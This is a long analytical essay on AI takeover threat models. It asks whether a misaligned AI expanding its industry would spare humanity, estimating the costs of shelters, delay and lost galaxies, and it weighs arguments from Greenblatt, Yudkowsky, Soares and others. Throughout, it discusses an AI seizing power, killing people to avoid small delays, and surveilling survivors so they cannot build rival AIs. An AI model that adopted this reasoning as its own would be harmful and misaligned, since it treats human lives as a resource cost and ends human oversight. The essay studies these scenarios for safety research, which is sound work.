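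Keeping a person alive in a shelter might take 5 to 10 kilowatts, mostly for growing food, which is several hundred times the 20 watts or so that a brain runs on. But both amounts soon become tiny next to the AI's total power, so Greenblatt is right that the early delay matters more than upkeep.

Another commenter under Redwood Research's notes argued that living bodies take up far too much matter. They estimated that a kilogram of matter could in theory perform at least 10³⁵ operations a second. If each person needs a hundred times their own weight to live comfortably, or about eight tonnes, that matter could perform roughly 10³⁹ operations in one second, which would take all existing computers three billion years. The commenter concluded that no misaligned AI would keep people in their bodies.

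The number applies equally to any eight tonnes of rock. Eight tonnes for everyone alive is 64 billion tonnes, about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass. In its first years the AI would have far more rock than its machines could use, and it could not compute at anything like that density, so leaving this matter to people would hardly delay it.

Uploading also raises the question of whether the AI has spared anyone. Greenblatt counts it as survival if people consent, or would be fine with it on reflection. A commenter worried that the AI could make people choose between death, a modest life in a shelter and a far richer life as an upload. Most might choose uploading, but the commenter thought such consent ambiguous at best. Another reader pointed out that an AI could store uploads without ever running them, which amounts to death. Greenblatt agreed, but expected that an AI with any motive to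 run them would do so, because running a few uses so little of its resources.

Greenblatt later became more pessimistic, partly because he was unsure what should count as extinction. In the comments, he gave perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity or does something about as bad to them, and perhaps a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction.

### Shelters

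The commenter who doubted the cost of bodies had a more basic objection about where the AI starts. It could use Earth as the base for sending probes to other galaxies, or use only as much of Earth as people could spare and rely on other planets for the rest. Building a solar swarm at full speed from Earth's material might be much faster than starting on the Moon and moving on to Mercury, where some delays would be harder to avoid. The commenter said they hadn't done a calculation but thought the difference could matter a great deal.

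Greenblatt answered that the AI doesn't have to choose at the beginning. It can expand at full speed on Earth until it has enough industry to build shelters, then build them, move people in, and finish expanding. If necessary, it can pause so that environmental damage doesn't kill anyone before they are sheltered. The delay lasts only as long as it takes to round people up and house them. He thought this would probably take less than a year and probably less than a month, at least if AI progress was fast.

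As a rough test of the plan, suppose each person gets ten tonnes of shelter and 5 to 10 kilowatts of power. Growing food would use nearly all of the power, because a person needs about 100 watts of food energy and crops under lamps turn perhaps 1% or 2% of electricity into food. Eight billion people would need 4 to 8 × 10¹³ watts and 80 billion tonnes of shelter. People currently add around 30 billion tonnes a year to their buildings, roads and machines.

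| | With today's industry | After six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ W | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W |
| Power for the shelters, as a share of this | 210% to 420% | 3% to 7% |
| Time to make the shelters, using all output | 2.7 years | 15 days |

An AI that tried to build the shelters on its first day would have to stop growing for years, and it still couldn't power them. After six doublings, it could build them in about two weeks and power them with a small share of its electricity.

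People would probably survive that long, since most could still live outdoors at the sixth doubling. In the middle case, heat would not begin to threaten large areas until the eighth doubling, a year later, and the ocean's slow warming would delay it further. The AI might therefore not need the pause that Greenblatt allows for. Carbon dioxide would not make the plan fail either. If industry kept today's mix of fuels through all six doublings, it would emit about 1,600 billion tonnes in three years, enough for roughly 0.7 °C of extra warming. Smoke would be a more urgent problem, because air pollution already kills several million people a year and unfiltered industry would produce 64 times as much of it by the sixth doubling.

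Until the shelters are ready, however, people depend on ordinary industry for food, clean water and medicine. Suppose these supplies take a tenth of today's industry. An AI that keeps the other 90% loses 0.15 of a doubling, by the formula for a smaller start. Building the shelters delays it another 15 days. Powering them takes 3% to 7% of its energy, which delays it by a further 0.05 to 0.10 of a doubling.

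| Case | Supplying people before the shelters are ready | Building the shelters | Powering the shelters | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (doubling every 2 years) | Nearly 4 months | 15 days | 5 to 10 weeks | 5 to 7 months |
| Middle (every 6 months) | 4 weeks | 15 days | 9 to 18 days | About 2 months |
| Fast (every 4 weeks) | 4 days | 15 days | 1 to 3 days | About 3 weeks |

All three totals are under a year, as Greenblatt expected. Only the fast case is under a month, which fits his condition that AI progress is fast. About half the delay in the middle case comes from supplying people before any shelters exist. Greenblatt's sequence can't avoid this delay, because people have to eat from the first week, when the AI has the least industry.

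These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If ordinary supplies took 30% of today's industry, they would cause a three-month delay in the middle case. Ten tonnes of shelter is also rather little, since a concrete building weighs about a tonne per square metre of floor and the crops need room too. At a hundred tonnes per person, construction after six doublings would take five months. But an industry that doubles every six months has to produce far more for its size than today's industry does, so multiplying today's output by 64 probably overestimates the construction time.

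Shelters also need cooling once the air outside becomes dangerous. Nearly all the power that people and crops use turns into heat indoors. Pumping that heat from a room at 20 °C into air at 60 °C takes at least 14% more power in theory, and perhaps a third more with real machines. The extra power would lengthen the delay in the middle case by less than a week.

Much later, the AI might want the ground under the shelters and could move them into space. Launching their 80 billion tonnes would take about 5 × 10²¹ joules if the launchers wasted nothing, which a complete solar swarm would collect in about 13 millionths of a second.

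### Keeping Earth habitable

The shelter plan answers the commenter's objection by giving up the planet's surface. If the AI wants people to keep living under an open sky, it can't run industry at full speed on Earth for long, so it matters again how fast industry can grow on the Moon and Mercury. Greenblatt separately estimated the delay in this case at under three years, and probably under one, but didn't say how he arrived at that.

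Suppose again that an unrestrained AI would build a hundred times as much industry on Earth as a restrained one, which would then have to double its industry 6.6 times in space to catch up. The table uses the formula for a cap to show the longest doubling time in space that keeps the delay within a given length.

| Longest acceptable delay | If industry on Earth doubles every 4 weeks | If industry on Earth doubles every 6 months |
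|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33 days | 6 months and 5 days |
| 1 year | 12 weeks | 7.8 months |
| 3 years | 6.3 months | 11.4 months |

Christiano's guess of about a month is right only if industry grows almost exactly as fast in space as on Earth. It is more plausible if an unrestrained AI would leave Earth early for its own reasons, since there would then be fewer doublings to make up. For the delay to be one day, the two doubling times would have to differ by less than four hours. It is hard to see why they would be that close unless industry doubled within days in both places, so a delay of hours or days is plausible mainly to someone who expects industry to grow about as fast as algae.

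Greenblatt's estimates allow a wider range. In the middle case, the delay would be about seven months with the Mercury plan's doubling time, but nearly eight years with the lunar plan's 20 months. Human engineers deliberately made the lunar plan cheap and slow, so it is probably a poor guide to what an AI could do, but the gap between the two figures is still a good reason to doubt "probably under one year".

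The commenter was also worried about delays that are hard to get around. Flight time adds little to the difference between a restrained and an unrestrained AI, because both have to fly to Mercury. Research and testing could add more. Suppose the AI needs two years to develop machines that can copy themselves in space, however many factories it has. In the fast case, industry on Earth reaches the heat limit in six months, and an unrestrained AI reaches a hundred times that level after about a year. Both then have to wait until the machines are ready. At that point the restrained AI has roughly a hundredth as much industry to send, and it needs 6.6 doublings in space to make up the difference, even if industry grows just as fast there. This would take six months if industry in space doubled every four weeks, and 3.3 years if it doubled every six months.

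The simple formula for a cap leaves this out because it assumes that the AI can move into space as soon as it reaches the limit. The restrained AI could reduce the damage by building machines while it waits and leaving them switched off, since idle machines give off no heat. The unrestrained AI could do the same, but it would gain relatively less because it reaches its own limit later and has less time to wait.

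Shading the planet would help more. Blocking a tenth of the sunlight would raise the cap to about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. An unrestrained AI's industry would then be 20 times the size of a restrained AI's, instead of 100 times, so the restrained AI would have 4.3 doublings to make up. If industry doubled every six months on Earth and every year in space, the delay would fall from 3.3 years to 2.2, within Greenblatt's limit of three.

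An AI that cared about other animals might have to preserve the surface, because it can move a person into a heated room with a supply of food but can't do much for a whale that way. One reader of Redwood Research's notes pointed out that if an AI valued whales or chimpanzees as much as people, protecting everything it cared about would take much more. Greenblatt accepted the point, though he thought an AI would more naturally care about what humans want. The reader added that even a weaker concern for animals would make a large difference, because there are so many of them and their ecosystems are so complex.

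### Leaving Earth untouched

An AI that left Earth completely alone would give up even the first seven doublings. It could take a little machinery with it, but couldn't mine or build on the planet afterwards.

Suppose the AI launches 1,000 tonnes of machines, which today's rockets could do in about a year. If machines make up a hundredth of the trillion tonnes of things people have made, the AI starts with a ten-millionth of the machines on Earth and needs about 23 doublings to match them. Even if industry grew as fast in space as on Earth, the delay would be nearly 12 years in the middle case and almost two years in the fast case. If industry doubled every six months on Earth and every year in space, an unrestrained AI would be 30 years ahead by the time its industry reached a hundred times the heat limit.

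This also assumes that 1,000 tonnes of machines could copy themselves without further supplies. If they needed chips from Earth, the AI would have to keep using people's factories, and the planet would not be left entirely untouched.

If the AI left Earth entirely to people, the delay would be much longer than anything in Greenblatt's or Christiano's estimates. Greenblatt's estimate for not destroying Earth does not apply to this case, because he was imagining an AI that did more, but not all, of its growing in space, which leaves room for a great deal of industry on the ground.

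### Where the exchange ended

The commenter came to agree with Greenblatt that the main questions are how much sparing people would slow the AI at first and how much the AI would value what it lost. They also agreed that leaving people one star would matter little to the AI, as long as people couldn't interfere with its other plans. Greenblatt put the loss of a star, some decades after the takeover, at far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources in all the galaxies an AI could reach. That is roughly right, though a little low. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, there are about four billion such galaxies, and if each has a hundred billion stars, one star is about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ of the total.

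The commenter conceded only that the loss from the early delay would be proportionally small. They never said whether the shelter plan had settled their worry about the Moon and Mercury. They still thought the absolute loss from sparing Earth looked very large, because so many galaxies would pass out of reach while the AI was catching up.

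## What a delay costs in galaxies that can no longer be reached

A patient AI loses something by waiting only if resources disappear in the meantime. They do, mainly because the universe is expanding. Every year a few more galaxies become too distant for anything launched from Earth ever to reach.

### Why there is a limit

The space between groups of galaxies is stretching faster and faster. Gravity holds together the 50 or so galaxies of the Local Group, but nearly everything outside it is moving away. A beam of light sent towards a distant galaxy will pass nearer ones on the way. But as space stretches, the beam passes fewer galaxies with each light-year it travels, and it will never reach a galaxy that starts too far away.

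Cosmologists simplify the problem by using present-day distances, which leave out any later stretching. Let *a*(*t*) be the scale of space at time *t* compared with today. When everything is twice as far apart as it is now, *a* is 2, and a year's travel at the speed of light counts for only half a light-year of present-day distance. The farthest that light leaving now can ever get is therefore

*R* = ∫ *c* d*t*/*a*(*t*),

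added up from today into the infinite future. Because *a* eventually grows exponentially, the total is finite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light-years.

The figure is easy to check. Ord assumes that matter makes up 30.8% of the universe's energy and dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, 69.2%. At today's rate of expansion, light would travel 14.4 billion light-years in the time space would take to double in scale if that rate of stretching stayed constant. Writing *u* for 1/*a* turns the sum into

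*R* = 14.4 × ∫₀¹ d*u*/√(0.308*u*³ + 0.692),

which does come to 16.5 billion light-years. Popular accounts, such as Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*, often give 18 billion instead. That would make the yearly loss less than a tenth smaller.

### The loss from a year's delay

A beam that leaves a year late misses the first year of its journey, in which it would have covered a full light-year of present-day distance. *R* therefore shrinks by one light-year for each year of delay. The volume within reach is proportional to *R*³, so the share lost in a year is

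3/(16.5 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | One part in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 trillion |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 66 billion |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 billion |
| 3 years | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 billion |

Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth fits this table well. Losing a trillionth of the reachable galaxies corresponds to a delay of two days, and losing a billionth to five and a half years. Greenblatt's guess of less than a billionth for preserving Earth also fits, since his upper limit of three years' delay would lose about half a billionth. Even a delay of 30 years, which might follow if the AI left Earth untouched and industry grew slowly in space, would lose only about five billionths.

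By Ord's figures, the AI could wait ten million years and lose only 0.2% of what it can now reach. His figure for a billion years, about 20%, is slightly high, since the formula gives 17%. Scientific American's *How Will Our Species Survive in an Ever-Expanding Universe?* warns that the vast majority of stars and galaxies will become unreachable over the next 100 billion years or so, which is true but has little bearing on a delay of three years.

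Ord concludes that a civilisation has no reason to rush if it can use the time to improve its chances. He had already argued in *The precipice* (2020) that the relative loss matters, not the number of galaxies. He says a year's delay would be worthwhile if it let a civilisation build probes that were faster by one part in five billion. In fact, a third of that improvement would be enough, because the volume within reach rises with the cube of the speed. That is about two centimetres per second for a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light.

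This helps a restrained AI less than it might seem, because an unrestrained AI could improve its probes too. But if both needed twenty years of research to design a good probe, and restraint meant that industry was ready after eighteen years instead of fifteen, the delay would not put any galaxies out of reach.

### Slower probes

A probe that maintains a constant fraction *f* of the speed of light can reach *f* times as far as light, and its range shrinks by *f* light-years a year. Because *f* cancels, the share lost to a year's delay is still 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. But at a tenth of the speed of light, the AI could reach only a thousandth of the volume that light could.

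To keep a constant speed, a probe would have to speed up again along the way, which it could do at galaxies it passes, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg consider probes that coast all the way. One launched at half the speed of light travels only about four billion light-years, roughly half as far as it would at constant speed.

A year's delay puts about the same share of galaxies out of reach whatever kind of probe the AI builds. A coasting probe that launches later has less time to travel, but it has also slowed down less by any given date. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's equations, launching a year later at 80% of the speed of light shortens a range of 7.6 billion light-years by about 0.46 light-years, which again loses 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable galaxies. The share is nearly the same at 50% and 99%.

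### Galaxies a year and stars a second

Estimates of this loss in absolute terms vary widely. Those on LessWrong include one galaxy a year and one every few years, Ord says three a year, and a popular figure is 60,000 stars a second. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from how many galaxies each person counts as reachable.

| Count | Galaxies within reach | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg, coasting from 50% of light speed | 116 million | One every 47 years |
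| Armstrong and Sandberg, from 80% | 762 million | One every 7 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, from 99% | 4.13 billion | One every 16 months |
| Ord, at light speed | 17.5 billion | 3 a year |
| Two trillion galaxies in the observable universe, at light speed | 90 billion | 16 a year |

Ord's count is about four times Armstrong and Sandberg's highest. Roughly half the difference comes from distance, because light reaches almost twice the volume that their fastest probes do. The rest comes from which galaxies they count. Armstrong and Sandberg include only "bright" ones, while Ord uses a later survey estimate that finds more than twice as many in the same volume. He rounds his 17.5 billion up to 20 billion because the number is very uncertain.

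The last row overstates the loss. It uses Freethink's figure of about two trillion galaxies in the observable universe and assumes they are spread evenly. As Ord explains, astronomers looking at great distances see the universe as it was long ago, when it had many more small galaxies that have since merged. Counting galaxies as they are today gives 400 billion. If surveys find many more faint galaxies, the AI will lose more of them each year, but the average galaxy will also be worth less.

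The same loss can be measured in stars per second. Three galaxies a year, with 100 billion stars each, come to about 10,000 stars a second. Ord thinks there are between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars within reach, which gives a loss of between 6,000 and 600,000 a second, so a figure of 60,000 is compatible with three galaxies a year.

Even at 6,000 stars a second, a mass equal to Earth's passes out of reach about every billionth of a second. The earlier comparison with the light of the Virgo Supercluster equated Earth's matter with ten minutes of delay, so it greatly understated the importance of delay relative to that matter.

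### The galaxies at the edge

A delay puts the most distant galaxies out of reach first, and these are the ones the AI would have reached last. Ord calculates that at a constant speed, probes get to half of all reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and to 99% within 100 billion. The galaxies lost in the first year of delay lie within a light-year of the limit of what can be reached. By the same equations, even a beam of light sent today would take more than 400 billion years to reach them, so an impatient AI would hardly care about losing them.

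The AI might also be able to save these galaxies by sending probes there first. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest design with an engine for slowing down is a five-kilogram antimatter probe launched at 99% of the speed of light. Sending 40 of these to one galaxy would take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ joules, including the energy to make their fuel. An industry at Earth's heat limit uses that much in about 30 hours. For probes at this speed, only one galaxy passes out of reach every 16 months, so even this industry would have enough energy to send probes to each galaxy in time.

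If that works, the number of galaxies lost depends on when the AI can launch its first probes, and hardly at all on when it completes its solar swarm. Restraint on Earth would then lose galaxies only if it delayed research or the construction of the first launcher. This simple calculation does not come from the literature, and it depends on many assumptions. Nobody can make antimatter by the kilogram, and the launcher would have to be in space and probably enormous. The AI would also have to trust a 30-gram machine to work after hundreds of billions of years. Still, the first launch would be delayed by no more than the whole economy is, so the true loss could be well below the figures in the first table.

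### Starlight that nobody collects

Stars keep burning fuel while the AI is delayed, and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* is mostly about this kind of loss. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster has 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay loses the equivalent of about 10²⁹ lives. If the people are biological, with ten billion per star, the loss is about 10¹⁴ lives a second.

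The losses from a delay are enormous compared with the number of people alive today, but small compared with everything the future could contain. Bostrom makes the second comparison when he estimates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Stars last for billions of years, so a delay of a year or two wastes only a small fraction of their light.

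The mass lost as starlight is smaller than the mass lost to expansion. Ord estimates that all reachable galaxies together emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of light, which carries away 4 × 10²⁹ kilograms a second. The stars that pass out of reach each second have at least ten thousand times that mass. Most of that difference would remain even if the AI could use only part of the energy in matter. According to Ord, material falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, whereas stars will radiate less than 0.1% of theirs over their whole lives.

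An AI that could live only on starlight would lose a larger share. Near home, a year's delay would lose it about one five-billionth of the Sun's remaining light, almost exactly the share of galaxies lost to the expansion of space. Farther away the share is smaller, even though the delay grows during the journey. A probe that leaves a year late reaches a typical galaxy about five years late, because space will have stretched fivefold by the time it arrives. It will arrive nearly 30 billion years from now, when today's Sun-like stars will have burned out. Much of the remaining light will come from red dwarfs, the smallest of which last for trillions of years, and five years of their light is a few trillionths of the total.

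Early starlight might not be very valuable to an AI that wanted to compute as much as possible, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. Ord notes that the same energy might allow a trillion times as much computation in 500 billion years as it does now, though other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help.

### Losing territory to other civilisations

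The AI could also lose galaxies to other civilisations. In *If loud aliens explain human earliness, quiet aliens are also rare* (2021), Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin and colleagues argue that humanity has appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. They explain this by proposing that "grabby" civilisations spreading through space will soon leave no empty places where a species like ours could evolve. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants, if they expanded, would meet one 200 million to two billion years from now. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

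A head start would matter more in a universe like that. Suppose the AI and its neighbours expand at the same speed *v* and meet after *T* years. If the AI starts a year late, its neighbours use that year to advance, and the border moves towards the AI by half the distance a probe travels in a year. The AI's territory has a radius of *vT*, so the share it loses is

3 × (*v*/2)/(*vT*) = 3/(2*T*).

If *T* is a billion years, this loss is 1.5 billionths of the AI's territory for each year of delay, about eight times the loss from cosmic expansion. It is 40 times the loss from expansion if *T* is 200 million years, and four times if *T* is two billion years. A three-year delay would lose the AI between two and 22 billionths of its territory, which is more than Christiano's highest guess.

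The number of galaxies lost would be much smaller, because the AI would have so few. If its final territory contained ten million galaxies, a year's delay with *T* at a billion years would lose it only one-seventieth of a galaxy. It would lose almost no galaxies to cosmic expansion, since it would run into its neighbours long before it came near the limit of 16.5 billion light-years.

The evidence for grabby civilisations is indirect. Hanson and colleagues infer how common they are from how early humanity appeared and from a model in which intelligent life must pass through several unlikely steps. Nobody has seen one, but this is weaker evidence against them than it may seem, because a civilisation spreading at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion.

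Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light could have reached us from 388 million galaxies, but apparently none did. Expanding civilisations may therefore be extremely rare or have appeared only recently. Or they may usually prevent anyone from evolving to notice them, in which case we can infer very little from our empty surroundings.

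If Hanson and colleagues are right, the largest loss from delay, as a share of what the AI could have, is territory taken by rivals. Otherwise, it is the galaxies that cosmic expansion puts out of reach, about a fifth of a billionth of the reachable total each year.

### If dark energy is not constant

All the figures for cosmic expansion assume that dark energy's density stays constant forever. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. If the density is constant, *w* is exactly −1. When Ord wrote his paper, measurements put *w* within about 10% of −1.

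An error of that size would make little difference. If *w* were −0.9 and nothing else changed, the limit would be about 19.4 billion light-years away, and a year's delay would put 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable galaxies out of reach. At −1.1, the limit would be 14.3 billion light-years away and the fraction lost would be 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If *w* stayed below −1 permanently, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which would be a much worse problem than the delay.

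The more important possibility is that dark energy is weakening. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs of this in a survey of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with other data, the survey favoured changing dark energy over a constant density by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars the team included. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery.

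The survey measures how the universe expanded in the past, so it can't determine what dark energy will do over the next hundred billion years. If dark energy weakened slightly and then levelled off, the limit would move outwards and a delay would put slightly fewer galaxies out of reach. If *w* rose above −1/3 and stayed there, expansion would stop accelerating and the limit would disappear. Light could eventually reach any galaxy, and a late start would not put any of them permanently out of reach.

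The AI's territory would still be limited. Ord points out that a civilisation that could travel without limit through a large enough universe would eventually meet others on every side. If it delayed, it would then lose whatever its neighbours took first and the fuel that stars burned before it arrived.

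## When a tiny loss can still be too high a price

An AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might easily accept losing 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe for each year of delay. Another AI, with what sounds like the same slight wish, might kill everyone to avoid a thousandth of that loss. The physics would be the same for both, but they would value the loss differently or face different risks while they waited.

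### A share or an amount

A commenter on Redwood Research's notes called it a fallacy to assume that an AI that cares slightly about people would give them a small share of its resources. If sparing Earth meant losing one galaxy, the AI might lose only a billionth of what it could reach, but that is still a hundred billion stars it could use for whatever it likes best. The commenter compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys peaches every time, instead of spending 1% of their fruit money on apples, unless they tire of peaches or want variety for its own sake.

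An AI like this places a fixed value on people, and it will delay its expansion only while the total loss from waiting is less than that value. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, it loses about 10,000 stars for each second of delay.

| The most the AI would give up to keep people alive | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|
| One star | A ten-thousandth of a second |
| A million stars | Under two minutes |
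| One galaxy | About four months |
| Ten galaxies | A little over three years |

If industry doubles every six months, housing everyone in shelters would delay the AI's expansion by about two months. The AI would lose half a galaxy by waiting that long, so it would have to value humanity more than half a galaxy to accept the delay. If the universe held more galaxies than expected, the longest delay the AI would accept would be shorter.

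Greenblatt replied that he was not relying on diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He uses "slight caring" to mean that the AI would actually devote between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources to people, however much that came to. If an AI likes people but would rather have one more galaxy, he calls that only a slight preference.

If a delay loses an AI a fraction *f* of the *N* galaxies it could reach, it loses *fN* galaxies. An AI that values people at *h* galaxies spares them only if *h* is greater than *fN*. For an AI willing to give up a share *s* of whatever it has, *h* is *sN*, so *N* cancels and it spares them if *s* is greater than *f*. If *s* is a billionth, it would accept up to five and a half years of delay.

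It is less obvious why an AI would want things in this second way. Its decisions may be a bargain among many drives, one of which has a billionth of the influence and is directed only at keeping people alive. That drive has no use for distant galaxies, so it would trade away all its influence over them for a few months of restraint at the start. The reader accepted that slight caring can work like this in people and in minds that resemble a parliament, but thought it a bad fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success.

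Even an AI with many drives might not compromise among them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines training that produces a goal with a hundred parts, and thinks at least one of them could probably always be satisfied a little more with more energy. If the AI adds the parts together, that one will outweigh the rest once billions of galaxies are at stake, but if it compromises among them, the others will keep their shares.

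Greenblatt bases his argument on how people behave. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or wipe out aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. But he concedes that an AI that cared purely about the final arrangement of matter would not give up resources to keep people alive. Such an AI would see no reason to prefer people to anything else it could make just because they were using the matter first.

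Another reader found it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share people's scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a few victims as for many. The reader argued that such an AI would be much worse at many other things. This is a good objection to an AI that misjudges quantities, but it has less force against one that knows exactly how many stars it is giving up and gives them up anyway. An AI's goals can depend on shares of resources without making it worse at arithmetic. Greenblatt answered only that a superintelligence might plausibly have preferences that don't grow in proportion to resources, and that these could be very inhuman.

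An AI's willingness to give up fixed shares of its resources also helps people only if some of those shares go to them. Yudkowsky notes that if Bernard Arnault spent $77 on one random thing after another, his fortune would run out before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. An AI could likewise support about 5.5 billion causes that each delayed it by a year, if the delays came one after another and each took the same share of its original resources. A commenter worried that an AI might care about a nearly endless number of things as much as it cares about people. But people are hardly a random pick from those things, since they produced much of what the AI learned from.

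The reader who brought up peaches also doubted that a slight preference would survive a long plan. An AI that chooses with some randomness might pick a preserved Earth if it chose only once, but a plan with many steps gives it many chances to switch to something it likes more. If it had a 90% chance of sticking to the plan at each of fifty steps, it would finish about once in 200 attempts. This is a bigger problem for keeping Earth habitable, which takes years of restraint, than for building shelters. Once people are housed, most of the delay is over and the AI would gain very little by changing its mind.

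Greenblatt himself raises a related problem. An AI might care about people but never get around to saving them, just as human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He considers this plausible but unlikely, partly because an AI running a huge industrial expansion would be better able to handle such priorities.

In the comments, he gave a probability of about 35% that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. Losing a ten-billionth corresponds to a delay of between six and seven months. That is long enough for the shelter plan if industry doubles every six months, but not for keeping Earth habitable if growth in space is slow. He is more hopeful that other civilisations would compensate the AI for sparing people. Even an AI that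 cared only about the arrangement of matter could accept this compensation, though the commenters doubted that anyone would offer it for humanity in particular.

### Impatience

An impatient AI loses value by waiting even if every galaxy stays within reach. If it discounts the future at a rate *r*, a resource it gets in *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) times as much to it as the same resource now. Delaying everything by *d* years then reduces the total value by a fraction 1 − e^(−*rd*), which is very nearly *rd* when *rd* is small.

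An AI that discounts the future at 1% a year loses 0.01/12, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴, of the future's value by waiting a month. The galaxies that pass out of reach in that month are 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total. The loss from discounting is therefore about 55 million times as large as the loss of galaxies.

If space stretches at a constant exponential rate, the two losses simply add up. An AI that starts late is in the same position as one that starts on time, except that its range is slightly smaller and it discounts everything slightly more. The fraction it loses is

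(*r* + 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰) × *d*,

with *r* measured per year. Impatience and cosmic expansion matter equally when *r* is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, and at that rate a resource takes 3.8 billion years to lose half its value. For an AI any less patient than that, the wait itself costs more than the lost galaxies.

The last column of the table gives the longest delay an AI would accept to keep people alive if it were willing to give up a billionth of what it values.

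| Yearly discount rate | Time for a resource to lose half its value | Cost of a month's delay | Longest delay accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Never | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.5 years |
| 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 billion years | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.7 years |
| 0.0012% | 58,000 years | One millionth | 44 minutes |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 69 years | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 seconds |

The third row corresponds to Greenblatt's threshold. In its notes, Redwood Research makes an exception for AIs that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay, and says that an extremely small motive might not stop them from letting people die. An AI at this threshold would be very patient by human standards, but if only a billionth of its concern were for people, it would wait less than an hour for them.

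An AI with a stronger motive to keep people alive would accept a longer delay. The notes give perhaps a 30% chance that an AI would accept a loss of more than a thousandth to do so. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a loss of a thousandth equals about five weeks of delay. That is enough for the three-week shelter plan in the fast case, where industry doubles every four weeks, but not for the two-month plan in the middle case.

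Greenblatt also argues that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from seizing power, especially if much of the value has faded by the time it succeeds, and has more reason to accept a deal that people offer now. The argument holds for very impatient AIs. If completing a solar swarm takes 22 years, an AI that discounts the future at 50% a year would value the finished swarm at about 1/60,000 of what having one today would be worth to it.

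But at a discount rate of 1% a year, the same wait reduces the swarm's value to the AI by only a fifth, which is unlikely to make it give up on controlling the solar system. An AI with a discount rate of a millionth of a percent a year could already be too impatient to spare people, while one with a rate of several percent could still be patient enough to want a takeover. Greenblatt's argument does little to rule out the wide range of rates in between.

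### Danger during the delay

Even a patient AI has reason to avoid delay. If it has a yearly chance *p* of losing everything, each extra year of waiting reduces what it expects to get by a fraction *p*. If *p* is above about 2 in 10 billion, this loss is larger than the loss from galaxies moving out of reach during that year. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in a hundred million years, a yearly chance some 55 times that threshold. An AI could see an asteroid coming and deflect it, but it would have trouble confirming that all other dangers together fall below the threshold.

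An AI would face danger in its early years even without restraint, so only the extra exposure caused by restraint counts. If the main danger is a disaster on Earth, the AI would be safe once it had a copy of itself and some working factories elsewhere. Restraint would barely delay that, because even an industry at the heat limit could easily launch the first machines. But a rival or saboteur could follow the AI into space. If the AI is safe only once its industry has outgrown every possible attacker, a three-year delay in growth may mean three more years of exposure. At a risk of one in a million a year, the expected loss from those three years would be more than 5,000 times the loss from the lost galaxies.

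Restraint could also make the AI safer, because an industry that doubles as fast as possible uses machines that nobody has tested for long. A few years of slower growth might reveal a fault before the AI had copied it everywhere. Since the threshold is so low, even a small improvement in safety would outweigh the galaxies lost to the delay.

If the AI spares people, the most obvious remaining danger is that they might build a second superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing them would be easier than guarding against this. To guard against it, the AI would have to make all its infrastructure robust against an unknown rival, or watch people closely enough to stop them from building one while they did their best to evade it.

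Carl Shulman replied in the comments that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person. Since the guards would be copies of machines that the AI used everywhere else, he expects them to use little energy compared with people's bodies, and less still compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources. Even if each person's guards used as much power as a human body, about 100 watts, guarding everyone would take 4% of the world's present energy use, or less than 0.1% after energy use had doubled six times.

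Early guards might be much less efficient. At a kilowatt per person, they would take about 40% of the energy the world uses today, so Shulman's reply is weaker in the first months than later. But the AI wouldn't need to guard everyone equally, because building a superintelligence takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity. An AI that controlled the data centres and chip factories would already have removed most of the danger.

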